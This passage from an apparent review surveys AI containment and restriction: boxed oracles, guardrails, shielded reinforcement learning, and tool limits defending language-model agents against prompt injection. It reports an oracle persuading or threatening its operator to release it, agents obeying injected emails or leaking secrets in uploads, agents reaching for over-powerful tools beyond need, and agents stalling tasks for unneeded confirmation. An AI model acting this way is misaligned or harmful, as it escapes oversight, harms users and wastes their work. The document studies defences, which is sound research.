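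They call a model *benign* if the reward in an episode doesn't depend on any outside event that the agent's actions in that episode caused. Their theorem is that, as β approaches 0,

P(from some episode onwards, the agent always plans with a benign model) → 1

An agent that plans with a benign model sees no benefit in outside power. The proof needs four main assumptions:

- The true model of the world is among those that the agent considers.
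- No information leaves the room while the door is shut.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true model.

The memory assumption is the least familiar. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) looked for evidence of it in ten simulated control tasks. For each task, they took the smallest neural network among the programs that scored above the median. The network's widest layer had 8 to 24 units in tasks with two to four numbers describing their state, and 400 and 1,600 units in the two tasks with 24 numbers. They treat this evidence as preliminary, and the fourfold gap between the two 24-number tasks suggests that width also depends on difficulty. A closer test would compare one environment with a larger one that contains it, as the world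 contains the room.

The theorem doesn't give the number of episodes before the agent becomes safe. For any fixed β, there may also be some chance that it never becomes safe. Lowering β reduces that chance, but it also lowers the true model's starting weight, which loosens Cohen and colleagues' bound on how much the agent relies on its mentor.

The argument for the period before the limit is only informal. The agent should learn that opening the door ends its reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible for an agent that starts with no knowledge, but much less so for one that has already learned about the world from a large body of text.

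Nobody can run BoMAI either, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues hope that designers can use the room and the short horizon in practical systems, but each system would need its own analysis.

### What the room costs

An agent in the room can't order supplies, run an experiment or repair a machine. It can propose an experiment, and the operator can return with the results in a later episode, but the agent has no reason to prepare for that episode or to choose the plan that works best in the long run. A project that takes months has to proceed in steps that each look good to the operator at the time.

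The operator also has to give the reward before leaving, so the reward can depend only on what the operator can judge on the spot. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this rewards convincing answers, which are correct only to the extent that the operator can recognize mistakes. The stock-picking oracle is rewarded based on actual prices a week later, while an agent in the room would be rewarded for a persuasive argument about prices. Waiting for the outcome makes the reward more reliable, but it also makes the agent's reward depend on events outside the room.

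Cohen and colleagues suggest several ways to improve the operator's judgement. In a later episode, the operator can ask for the best argument that an earlier proposal will fail. Two agents in the room can also argue opposite sides of a question, with both losing if the door opens early. Or the agent can choose text that it expects to make the operator's forecasts more accurate. Cohen and colleagues regard deception within the room as a fault that people can find and correct over time, because the agent isn't using it to gain power. This view is reasonable for answers that people can test safely, but not for a plan whose first failure would be a disaster.

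### The person who reads the answer

The agent's answers affect the outside world even if it has no motive to influence it. An indifferent agent also has no reason to avoid harm. If it produces a convincing design for a chemical plant with a dangerous flaw that the operator can't see, the operator will take the flawed design out of the room. The short horizon protects people from an agent that would use them to gain power, but it doesn't make the agent's advice good.

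Cohen and colleagues also consider an agent that threatens to cause harm outside the room unless it gets a high reward. They reply that the agent can do nothing outside without the operator's help, so the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This depends on the operator recognizing any action that would serve the agent and refusing to take it. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal games in which one person played an oracle and tried to persuade another to release it, and succeeded surprisingly often. Both players were human and the games weren't controlled experiments, so we can't infer from them how often an AI would succeed.

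The people asking the questions can also cause harm. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) observes that access to an oracle is a source of power. Information that helps a defender could also enable the defender to sabotage an attacker, so even if the oracle is confined to a sealed room, someone has to decide whom it should serve.

### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, revived the oracle idea with a different kind of restriction. They argue that an AI poses the dangers that concern them only if it combines intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goals. Their proposed *Scientist AI* keeps the intelligence, has very little ability to act, and is meant to have no goals. One part generates theories that explain the available data. The other estimates the probability that a possible answer to a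 question is true, averaging over the theories and weighting each by how well it fits the data and how simple it is.

A probability to three decimal places has 1,001 possible values, so it carries about 10 bits, like an answer from a list of 1,024. But the protection comes from the training objective rather than the short answer, and the system can also write long explanations. Under that objective, each question has exactly one correct probability, so a system that reached the optimum would have no freedom to choose a different answer for its effect on the reader. It would also keep no memory between questions, which would make it harder to pursue a plan across them.

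*Oracle AI*, an entry on the Alignment Forum's wiki, includes the objection that any intelligent system has to select correct beliefs from many incorrect ones, and that this selection process already has a goal. Bengio and colleagues agree that some versions of this goal are dangerous, because a system that maximized its long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable. They would therefore train their system on a fixed set of data, so that it could improve its score only by changing its own parameters.

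Self-fulfilling predictions are harder to rule out. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure, while a prediction of survival may keep the bank open. Either prediction would be correct once published, so the system could choose which outcome occurs. Bengio and colleagues borrow the counterfactual oracle's solution, which is to ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. But if the training data imply that this situation is impossible, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer fits the objective. As a further check, a second copy of the system would estimate whether showing the answer could cause harm.

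All this is a research plan. When Bengio and colleagues described it, researchers had tried the proposed methods only on narrow scientific theories, with networks much smaller than those of leading AI models. As with BoMAI, the firm guarantee holds only in a limit, because training would reach the single correct probability only with unlimited computing power. Real systems would approximate it.

A more practical objection is that people will want agents. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could turn their system into one by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answer and feeding back the result. A person who did this often would soon write a short program that acts on every answer. They also argue that competition between companies and between countries favours AI systems that act on their own. An oracle stays restricted only as long as its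 owners accept slower and less convenient work.

They therefore propose a second use for Scientist AI, as a guardrail on agents that others build anyway. The agent proposes an action, the guardrail estimates the probability of harm, and software blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The estimate accounts for every plausible theory, so the guardrail can block an action that only an unlikely theory predicts to be harmful. This caution makes the agent less useful. Suppose the threshold is 1 percent, and a theory with 2 percent of the weight predicts certain harm while the others predict none. The guardrail blocks the action, even though 98 of every 100 such actions would be harmless if its probabilities are accurate.

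Bengio and colleagues add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find a way around it. To protect people from the most capable agents, someone would have to build an equally capable system that isn't an agent, but because of competition, most effort goes into agents.

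## A learning agent whose unsafe actions are blocked

Researchers have tested simpler guardrails than the one Bengio and colleagues proposed. The agents in these tests use *reinforcement learning*, which means they try actions and repeat those that bring reward. Such an agent normally finds out that an action is harmful by taking it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) added a separate program, the *shield*, which blocks any action after which safety could no longer be guaranteed. The agent can still choose any other action.

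Engineers compute the shield before training starts from a written definition of unsafe states and a model of what each action can lead to. They don't use the agent's reward in this computation, so the shield blocks the same actions whatever the agent is rewarded for.

### Computing the safe set

A shield has to act while the agent can still avoid the danger, so engineers first have to work out which states allow this. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before it reaches the edge, so a shield that blocked only the last metre would act too late.

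For example, a delivery robot might have two commands, forward and back, and move along a row of six places. On the ramp and the landing, its wheels may slip when it tries to reverse.

| Place | Forward leads to | Back leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | Aisle | Dock |
| Aisle | Shelf | Dock |
| Shelf | Ramp | Aisle |
| Ramp | Landing | Shelf, or landing after a slip |
| Landing | Stairwell | Ramp, or stairwell after a slip |
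| Stairwell (unsafe) | – | – |

The computation starts with W₀, all the states that are not unsafe, and shrinks it in rounds:

Wₖ₊₁ = the states in Wₖ with at least one action whose possible results all lie in Wₖ

1. W₀ contains every place except the stairwell.
2. The landing drops out, because forward leads to the stairwell and back may lead there.
3. The ramp drops out, because both commands can now lead to the landing.
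4. The shelf stays, because back leads to the aisle. The aisle and the dock stay too. Nothing has changed in this round, so the computation ends.

The safe set is the dock, the aisle and the shelf. Within it, the shield blocks only the forward command at the shelf. Driving onto the ramp does no harm in itself, but once the robot is there, neither command is certain to keep it away from the stairs. Because the computation works backwards from the outcome, the shield blocks every route to the stairs that the model contains.

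Alshiekh and colleagues give a larger example, a 100-litre water tank whose valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. While the valve is open, up to 2 litres flow in each second, and there may be no outflow. Opening it at 94 litres causes no overflow in that second, but the level could reach 100 before the valve may close again, so the shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

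Balogh (2026) gives an example of harm through neglect in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*. A simulated agent has two steps left to answer a request for water, and the only water on hand is poisoned. It can hand over the poisoned water, carry on with its own task, or replace the water now and serve it in the next step. Carrying on harms nobody during that step but leaves too little time to help safely, so the program that checks the agent's actions permits only the replacement. When Balogh removed this program's ability to look ahead, the agent missed deadlines it could have met.

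A fixed list of banned actions ignores the state the agent is in. Banning forward movement everywhere would stop the robot from driving into the stairwell, but also from ever leaving the dock. Engineers can apply a fixed list without a model, so it suits actions that are unacceptable in every state. For actions that are sometimes safe, Alshiekh and colleagues argue that some model is needed, because without one nobody can know when to allow them.

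### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts these methods by how they handle an unsafe action. For example, a company might cap spending at $750,000 when its agent would otherwise spend $900,000.

- *Masking* removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses, so the agent picks an amount up to 0.75.
- *Replacement* lets the agent choose and then substitutes some safe action, such as a random permitted amount or a fixed fallback of spending nothing.
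- *Projection* substitutes the safe action closest to the agent's choice, here 0.75.

Projection needs a measure of the distance between actions, which may not exist when the actions are a list of separate commands. Replacement works even on an agent that was trained without the shield. But an agent trained with replacement may never learn to avoid the blocked actions, so engineers have to keep the shield running after training. Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor (a small aircraft with four rotors). All the methods kept both systems safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms.

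Projection can also slow learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) traces this to *action aliasing*, in which many unsafe actions are replaced by the same safe one. Under the cap of 0.75 million, proposals of 0.8, 0.9 and 1 million all lead to spending of 0.75 million and earn the same reward. Suppose the right amount is 0.6 million and the agent currently proposes 0.9 million. Trying 0.85 or 0.95 million doesn't change the reward, so the agent doesn't learn to propose less, and the company keeps spending 0.75 million.

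The effect depends on where engineers put the projection. If they treat it as part of the environment, the agent estimates from experience how reward depends on its choices. A perfect estimate would be flat across the aliased choices, but a rough one may still slope in a useful direction. If they build the projection into the agent's own policy, the learning algorithm differentiates through it, and the learning signal in the direction of the projection is always exactly zero.

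In the environment version, engineers usually subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the agent's chosen action and the one that replaced it. A proposal of 0.85 then scores better than one of 0.95. In the policy version, engineers can add this distance to the quantity that training minimizes. Markgraf and colleagues also propose training a second network to predict future penalties. They tested these remedies with several penalty weights on four simulated tasks. The table gives average returns (total reward per test run) for a learning algorithm that picks a single action in each state. Each remedy is shown at its best weight. Returns closer to zero are better.

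| Task | Projection in environment | With penalty | Projection in policy | With better of two remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Steadying a quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Steering around obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Running a building's heating and battery | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

The remedies improved the policy version on every task, but that version needed roughly 3 to 12 times as much computing time as the environment version. Results varied widely between runs, so the small differences in the table mean little, but some effects were much larger. With another algorithm, which adds randomness to its actions, the pendulum agent scored −177 and the projection changed the agent's action about 170 times per run. Adding the distance term raised the score to about −7.

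The projection blocks unsafe actions throughout, so the penalty only has to guide learning. A badly chosen penalty weight doesn't make the system unsafe, but it can make the agent less useful. In the environment version of the pendulum task, the largest weight lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5.

### Reward and violations with and without a shield

In the 2017 experiments, shields reduced the agents' performance little or not at all. A simulated car learning to drive around a block never hit a wall with the shield, and it learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield kept a submarine from running out of oxygen without changing the agent's performance. Crashes in the driving task brought a penalty and a restart, so the shield blocked few actions that would have increased the car's reward.

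Newer experiments include tasks in which risky actions can earn more reward, and they use *probabilistic* shields, which permit a small risk. Suppose the delivery robot slips on 10 percent of its attempts to reverse. If it always tries to reverse, its chance of ending in the stairwell is about 1.1 percent from the ramp and 11 percent from the landing. A shield that allows at most a 5 percent risk would let the robot move onto the ramp but not onto the landing.

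In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) tested shields with this limit in five simulated environments of 202 to 2,000 states. The researchers gave the shield the possible transitions but not their probabilities. It estimated those from the agent's experience and was recomputed every 1,000 episodes. The unshielded agents received a penalty for safety violations instead. The researchers repeated each run 100 times.

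In the *crossroads* environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one where it may slip into an unsafe state, then follows its chosen road for 100 steps. In the *gravity* environment, it earns reward at checkpoints close to a gravity well, and later checkpoints are riskier. The table shows the trained agents' average reward and the share of their episodes that were unsafe.

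| Shield | Crossroads reward | Crossroads unsafe | Gravity reward | Gravity unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.57 | 40.1% | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Looks 25 steps ahead | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| Looks 50 steps ahead | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| Looks 100 steps ahead | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| Looks 200 steps ahead | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

At the crossroads, shields that looked up to 75 steps ahead made no difference, because the risk on the more rewarding road is too far away when the agent chooses. Looking 100 steps ahead eliminated the violations but also cut the reward by almost half. The unshielded agents faced a strong penalty, but the more frequent rewards outweighed it.

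The reward lost in the gravity results has roughly two sources. A shield computed from the true probabilities, also looking 100 steps ahead, earned 19.86 with 4.5 percent of episodes unsafe. That is about 10.5 points less than the agent earned with no shield, and this loss comes from enforcing safety itself. The learned shield earned another 11.6 points less, with slightly fewer violations, mostly because the true probabilities were unknown. The first loss hardly counts as lost usefulness, since the unshielded agent ended 99 of every 100 episodes unsafely and would be of little use to a designer. The second loss does reduce usefulness, because a shield with better estimates of the probabilities would have permitted much more at nearly the same risk.

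Limiting the risk from each state also doesn't limit the total risk. A robot that drives onto the ramp 100 times, at 1.1 percent each time, has about a 67 percent chance of ending in the stairwell. Brorholt and colleagues accept this weakness to keep the computation manageable. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) instead give the agent a risk budget for the whole run and track how much remains. With a budget of 5 percent, the robot could make four trips.

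### The cost of an uncertain model

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could force a safety violation afterward. A more precise model rules out more environments, which lets the shield allow more actions. If the engineers learned that the robot never slips on the ramp, the ramp would join the safe set. If they learned that it never slips on the landing either, only the stairwell would be off limits.

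Learning from data how likely the robot's wheels are to slip takes many attempts. Suppose the wheels never slip, but the engineers can learn this only from test runs. After ten attempts without a slip, a 95 percent confidence interval for the chance of slipping still extends to 31 percent. If the true chance were that high, the risk from the ramp would be 12 percent, so a shield that uses this worst-case figure and has a limit of 5 percent must block the ramp. After 17 attempts without a slip, the worst-case risk falls to 4.5 percent, and the shield can permit the ramp.

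Larger environments need more data for each action, because all the intervals have to be right at once. After 100 attempts without a slip, the interval extends to 3.6 percent if this is the only unknown probability. If it is one of 1,000 unknown probabilities, the interval has to extend to 10 percent to give the same overall confidence.

The robot can make these attempts only on the ramp, and a cautious shield keeps it off the ramp. Brorholt and colleagues found that their early shields couldn't distinguish actions known to be risky from actions that the agent had hardly tried. They therefore let the agent pick a random action 5 percent of the time, even if the shield would block it. Agents in two of the environments missed better routes without these exceptions, but allowing them means that the shield no longer gives full protection during training.

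Caution can even make the trained agent less safe. In a task where an aircraft has to avoid another plane, 8.3 percent of episodes were unsafe with the standard learned shield, above the 5 percent limit. The agent had found an imperfect route early and had much more data on it than on the alternatives, so the shield rated the route as relatively safe and kept the agent on it. Shields that used optimistic safety estimates for unfamiliar actions gave the agent more chance to find a safer route.

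Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid risky exploration by collecting the data in a simulator before training. They sampled every action in every state between 10 and 20,000 times, then computed a shield that is safe for all probabilities consistent with the data, with 95 percent confidence. They tested the method on media streaming, a grid world and the game *Pacman*. With few samples, the agents received less reward than agents whose shield used the true probabilities, and in a slippery version of *Pacman* no shield could meet the safety requirement. With more samples, the difference in reward became small.

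Shields built as if the estimated probabilities were exact often let agents earn high rewards with little data, but they frequently missed the safety requirement. The tests used three training runs and 15 evaluation episodes, too few to detect rare violations, so the evidence that the cautious shields are safe comes mainly from the proof. The proof also assumes that the data come from the environment where the agent will work. If they came from a simulator with the wrong slip rate, the estimated probabilities could be precise but wrong for the real robot, and the proof would not apply to it.

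### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee holds only if the model includes every outcome relevant to safety, though the model can otherwise be much simpler than the world. If the real inflow to the water tank were 3 litres per second instead of 2, the shield would still permit opening the valve at 93 litres, and the tank could overflow before the valve closed. The shield computed by Alshiekh and colleagues has to work only in worlds that fit the model, so their computation counts any departure from the model as a success for the shield. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that methods with hard guarantees can't be used where no model covers every safety-relevant outcome.

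The guarantee also covers only what the engineers have defined as unsafe. The shield in *Seaquest* enforced two rules about when the submarine had to surface and when it was not allowed to. Neither rule covered collisions with other objects, so the shield did nothing to prevent them. A shield would protect the vase from the box-moving robot only if someone had defined breaking it as unsafe. Krasowski and colleagues also note that engineers often weaken the safety requirement so that unavoidable accidents caused by others, such as another driver, don't count as violations.

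## Language-model assistants with fewer tools and permissions

A shield needs a model of every outcome that matters for safety, and engineers rarely have such a model for an inbox, a company's code or the web. Developers of language-model agents therefore restrict the agent's *tools*, which they can list. A tool is a function that software runs for the model, such as one that sends an email to a given address. The model writes the tool's name and arguments, and the software makes the call. If the software refuses, the tool does not run, so what the model wrote has no outside effect.

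Limiting an assistant's tools and permissions follows the *principle of least privilege*, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in *The protection of information in computer systems* (1975). It states that a program should hold only the authority its current task requires. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) apply it to an assistant that has to summarize an email. The assistant doesn't need to send, forward or delete anything, so the software shouldn't offer it those tools.

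Most tests of this idea use *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. The model receives the user's request and the hidden instructions as the same kind of text and may follow either. An agent that follows the attacker acts as if its own objective were misspecified, so the tests are also some evidence about agents with misspecified objectives. Those agents, however, might search harder for a way around a restriction.

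The most common test is AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in a simulated bank, office, travel agency and workplace chat. Researchers measure the share of tasks the agent completes and the share of attacks in which it does what the attacker wanted.

### A short list of tools

In the simplest design, a language model reads the user's request and the names of all the tools, then picks the tools the task seems to need. The software removes the rest before the agent starts. An attacker can't influence this choice through an email, because it is made before the agent reads any email.

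*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compares published runs of this filter on 76 AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The agent completed 69.7 percent of the tasks with the short list and 67.1 percent without it, a difference of two tasks. Attacks succeeded 6.5 percent of the time with the short list, compared with 40.2 percent for a weak defence that only marks outside text as untrusted.

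The filter's weakness is that it can only keep or remove whole tools. If the user wants to email Alice an update, the list has to include the email tool, and the agent can then email anyone.

### Tools that appear when the task needs them

Iyer and Babu's *risk-aware causal gating* draws up a new list at every step. Each tool has a written description of what it needs, what it produces and how risky it is. A risky tool's description also names an authorization that must be in place first, such as a confirmed recipient. Before each of the agent's choices, the software does the following:

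1. It searches for the cheapest sequence of tools that leads to the goal. Each tool adds its ordinary cost plus λ times its risk, which is 0 for low, 1 for medium and 4 for high.
2. It shows the agent only the tools for the next step of that sequence.
3. It hides any medium- or high-risk tool whose authorization is missing.
4. If this leaves nothing, it shows the least risky tool that can supply the missing authorization. If no such tool exists, it stops and asks for a person's help.

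Here λ affects only which tools the agent sees, not its reward. If every tool has a base weight of 1, a single high-risk step has a weight of 1 + 4λ and six low-risk steps have a total weight of 6. The software selects the route with the lower total, so it selects the six-step route once λ is above 1.25.

Iyer and Babu first tested this on 182 tasks with a simple program that obeys an attacker whenever the necessary tool is visible. When all tools were visible, every attack succeeded. A filter that showed only the tools for the next step but ignored risk cut the attack success rate to 25 percent, and risk-aware gating cut it to zero. The program completed every task in all three cases. When λ was 0.5, it completed only 89 percent of tasks, because the search still chose short routes through dangerous tools, which the software then hid.

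On 80 of the tasks, seven language models, including Claude Opus 4, gave the same result of 25 percent with the risk-blind filter and zero with gating. The results match because Iyer and Babu wrote 20 of the 80 tasks so that the risk-blind filter would show a dangerous tool too early. The test therefore confirms that the software hides what it should, but it doesn't measure how often this problem would arise in real tasks.

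Gating also depends on where the authorizations come from. When Iyer and Babu let the attacker's text record an authorization, the success rate went back to 25 percent. Once the agent can legitimately see the email tool, gating doesn't check what the agent writes or to whom.

### Rules about each call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) checks the arguments of a tool call as well as the tool. The paper gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice.

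1. From the request alone, a language model writes a rule that lets the agent search for that email and do nothing else.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's chat account. The model proposes rules that also permit reading email and posting to the chat. These allow new calls, so they need approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's chat name. The model proposes to permit posts to that name only. This removes options, so it takes effect at once.
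4. One of the recent emails tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule permits sending email, so the software refuses the call and tells the agent to continue with its task.

If A(P) is the set of calls that the rules P allow, new rules P′ take effect without approval only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A *solver*, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, compares the proposed rules with the current ones. An attacker may fool the language model into proposing looser rules, but the solver will detect that they are looser. Between approvals, the agent's set of options can only stay the same or shrink.

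With GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. Without attacks, task completion fell from 79.4 to 76.3 percent, according to the summary in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026). During attacks, it rose from 54.0 to 61.3 percent, probably because an agent that can't follow the attacker's instructions is more likely to return to its own task.

Shi and colleagues approved every proposed expansion automatically in this test, to simulate a careless user. The initial rules provided most of the protection, since attacks succeeded only 2.5 percent of the time when the rules never changed. When a careful person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded. On a second benchmark, attack success fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. In most of the attacks that still succeeded, the attacker's tool closely resembled one that the task needed.

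### A plan made before reading anything

*CaMeL*, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), fixes the agent's steps in advance. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe how it divides the work between two language models:

1. The *privileged* model sees the user's request and no outside text. It writes the whole plan as a short program.
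2. Ordinary software runs the program.
3. When the program needs something from an email or a file, the *quarantined* model reads the text and returns the value. It can't change the program, and the privileged model never sees the value.
4. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, the software checks these records against rules for that tool.

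The fourth step is necessary because a fixed plan can go wrong even when its steps are right. For example, if the plan is to read an invoice and pay it, the money goes to an attacker if the attacker wrote the account number.

The plan has to be simple enough for software to check. CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of the programming language Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing this restricted Python with a smaller language, because some of Python's features make it hard to prove where information can flow.

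Singh and Srinivasa report that CaMeL solved 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. Stricter checks can lower task completion further. Girrens and Wang built a related system and measured it with and without checks on the flow of data. Turning the checks on reduced attack success to zero but also reduced task completion from 53.0 to 29.0 percent. The checks mainly rejected plans that used outside information in an important action. Many legitimate tasks require this, such as paying the amount on an invoice.

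### Tasks completed and attacks prevented

The table also includes results from *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which tested three of the designs on 60 tasks that an agent can't plan fully in advance. The first figure in each pair is without the restriction and the second is with it.

| Restriction | Test | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Share of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
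| Short tool list | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 67.1% → 69.7% | over 40% → 6.5% | over 80% |
| Risk-aware gating | Iyer and Babu's tasks, seven models | 100% → 100% | 25% → 0% | 100% |
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 79.4% → 76.3% | 39.9% → 1.0% | 97% |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | 84% → 77% | – | – |
| Short tool list | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 53.3% → 8.3% | 37.8% → 4.2% | 89% |
| Progent | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 53.3% → 6.7% | 37.8% → 1.7% | 96% |
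| CaMeL | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 53.3% → 0% | 37.8% → 0% | 100% |

Each result should be compared only with its own baseline. The two undefended GPT-4o agents on AgentDojo differ by 12 points because the tests used different versions of the model and different sets of tasks. For risk-aware gating, "without" refers to the filter that ignores risk, and the completion figures cover only tasks that need a risky tool.

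Other researchers have obtained quite different figures for the same designs. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports usefulness scores for Progent of 93.7 percent on one test and 69.2 percent on another. CaMeL scored 31.0 percent on the first test.

An agent can also have a low rate of successful attacks because it hardly does anything. On AgentDyn, CaMeL prevented every attack but completed no tasks.

Most of these figures are for older models. Li and colleagues chose them because developers have probably trained newer models to resist the standard attacks. A model that already resists attacks gains less from a restriction. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, attacks on an unrestricted Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8 percent of the time, and Progent reduced this to 0.5 percent.

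### Where usefulness is lost

On AgentDojo, restrictions seem to reduce usefulness only slightly because the request usually shows which tools the agent will need. According to Li and colleagues, only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. Every AgentDyn task requires this. For example, an online shop may email a login code when the agent tries to buy something. The request to buy doesn't mention email, so a filter that chooses tools from the request alone may have removed the email tools. Filtering tools this way reduced completion on AgentDyn from 32 of the 60 tasks to 5.

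CaMeL fails on such tasks because its program can't add a step when the agent discovers it needs one. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) observes that fixed plans have so far worked only where the agent has a few well-defined actions whose effects it knows beforehand, which isn't true on the web. A planner can prepare for some surprises by writing branches in advance. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), for example, a plan can check whether the screen shows a login page and continue accordingly. But the planner never sees the screen, and making the system useful took about as much engineering as earlier computer-use agents needed.

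Progent can change its rules during a task, but GPT-4o completed only 4 of the 60 tasks with it. Longer tasks give Progent more chances to block a necessary call. If the rules correctly permit each necessary call 95 percent of the time, a task with three calls can be completed 86 percent of the time and a task with seven calls 70 percent. The actual losses were larger because Progent's errors built up until it blocked nearly every useful tool late in the task. The loss was smaller with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose completion rate fell from 51.7 to 25.0 percent.

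A person can approve the additional permissions but must be available and pay attention. Shi and colleagues found that only 6 percent of rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval. The share would probably be higher on tasks that require more replanning. Agents also ask for permission when no software requires it. In early AgentDyn runs, they often stopped to ask for confirmation and left the task unfinished, so Li and colleagues instructed them to finish without asking.

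Refusing a call reduces an agent's usefulness less if the agent can do something else instead. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system that can suggest a safe alternative when it blocks a request, such as saving an email as a draft. With GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo, the system reduced attack success from 31.5 to 0.6 percent and completed 60.8 percent of tasks, compared with 70.1 percent without protection.

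Someone also has to write the restrictions. Iyer and Babu's method needed a risk label for each of 100 tools, and the two people who assigned the labels disagreed about cases as simple as creating a draft email. When they disagreed, they chose the higher-risk label, which is safer but can add an authorization step. CaMeL needs rules for each tool, and Girrens and Wang point out that its guarantees depend on those rules being correct and complete. Progent avoids most of this work by having a language model write the rules, but the model's mistakes block useful calls or permit harmful ones.

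### One tool that can do almost anything

An agent with only five tools can still have many options if one of the tools is a command line, which runs any instruction the agent types. The 95 characters on a standard keyboard can form about 10³⁹ different texts of 20 characters. Most do nothing, but others read, delete or send files, or install new programs, and the agent can combine commands into longer plans. Taking away this agent's tool for deleting files restricts it very little, because it can delete the same files from the command line.

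Rules that limit a tool's arguments work well for a payment tool, where the software can compare the amount and the recipient with what the task requires. For a command line, the only argument is the text of the command, and many different commands can have the same effect. A program that checks the text beforehand may not recognize what the command will do.

Singh and Srinivasa therefore compare such checks with a *sandbox*, an environment that limits which files and network connections a command can use, however the agent words the command. They tested both on a coding agent with a small set of simulated tasks. A sandbox without network access prevented all the harm they measured, but in the larger test the agent completed only 12 of 24 harmless runs, because the other 12 required it to upload a report.

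Singh and Srinivasa then let a separate program deliver requests to an approved service. The uploads worked again, but so did attacks that hid a secret in the upload, because the program checked where the data was going and not what it contained. A rule that accepted only the exact expected report stopped these attacks in a small follow-up test. It also rejected honest reports with slightly different formatting, until they changed it to ignore those differences. The rule worked because they knew what the report should say, but when an agent writes something new each time, the software has no expected text to compare it with.

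### Permitting less and asking the agent to use less

A developer can leave a powerful tool in place and ask the agent to avoid it. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents use more power than they need. In each of 544 simulated tasks, the agent had three ordinary tools and three powerful ones, and any of the six could complete the task alone. For example, it could change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the database. Each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error on the first call and worked on the second.

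Six of the eleven models used a powerful tool in more than 30 percent of tasks before trying all the ordinary ones. The smallest models were among the worst. Qwen3-8B did this in 64.9 percent of tasks, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10 percent. Errors caused much of this behavior. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

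Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce its unnecessary use of powerful tools. In one small model, it raised the refusal rate from 21.6 to 85.8 percent, but unnecessary use of powerful tools also rose, from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. Training aimed directly at such use worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9 to 27.0 percent with little change in its scores on general tests.

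*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, October 2026) used the same tasks to test two simpler measures on eight models. One was an instruction to use the least powerful tool that would work and to retry after errors. The other was a label on each tool that gave its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. Software enforced neither. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-397B, which improved the most.

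| Guidance | Powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Powerful tool at any point | Completed without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

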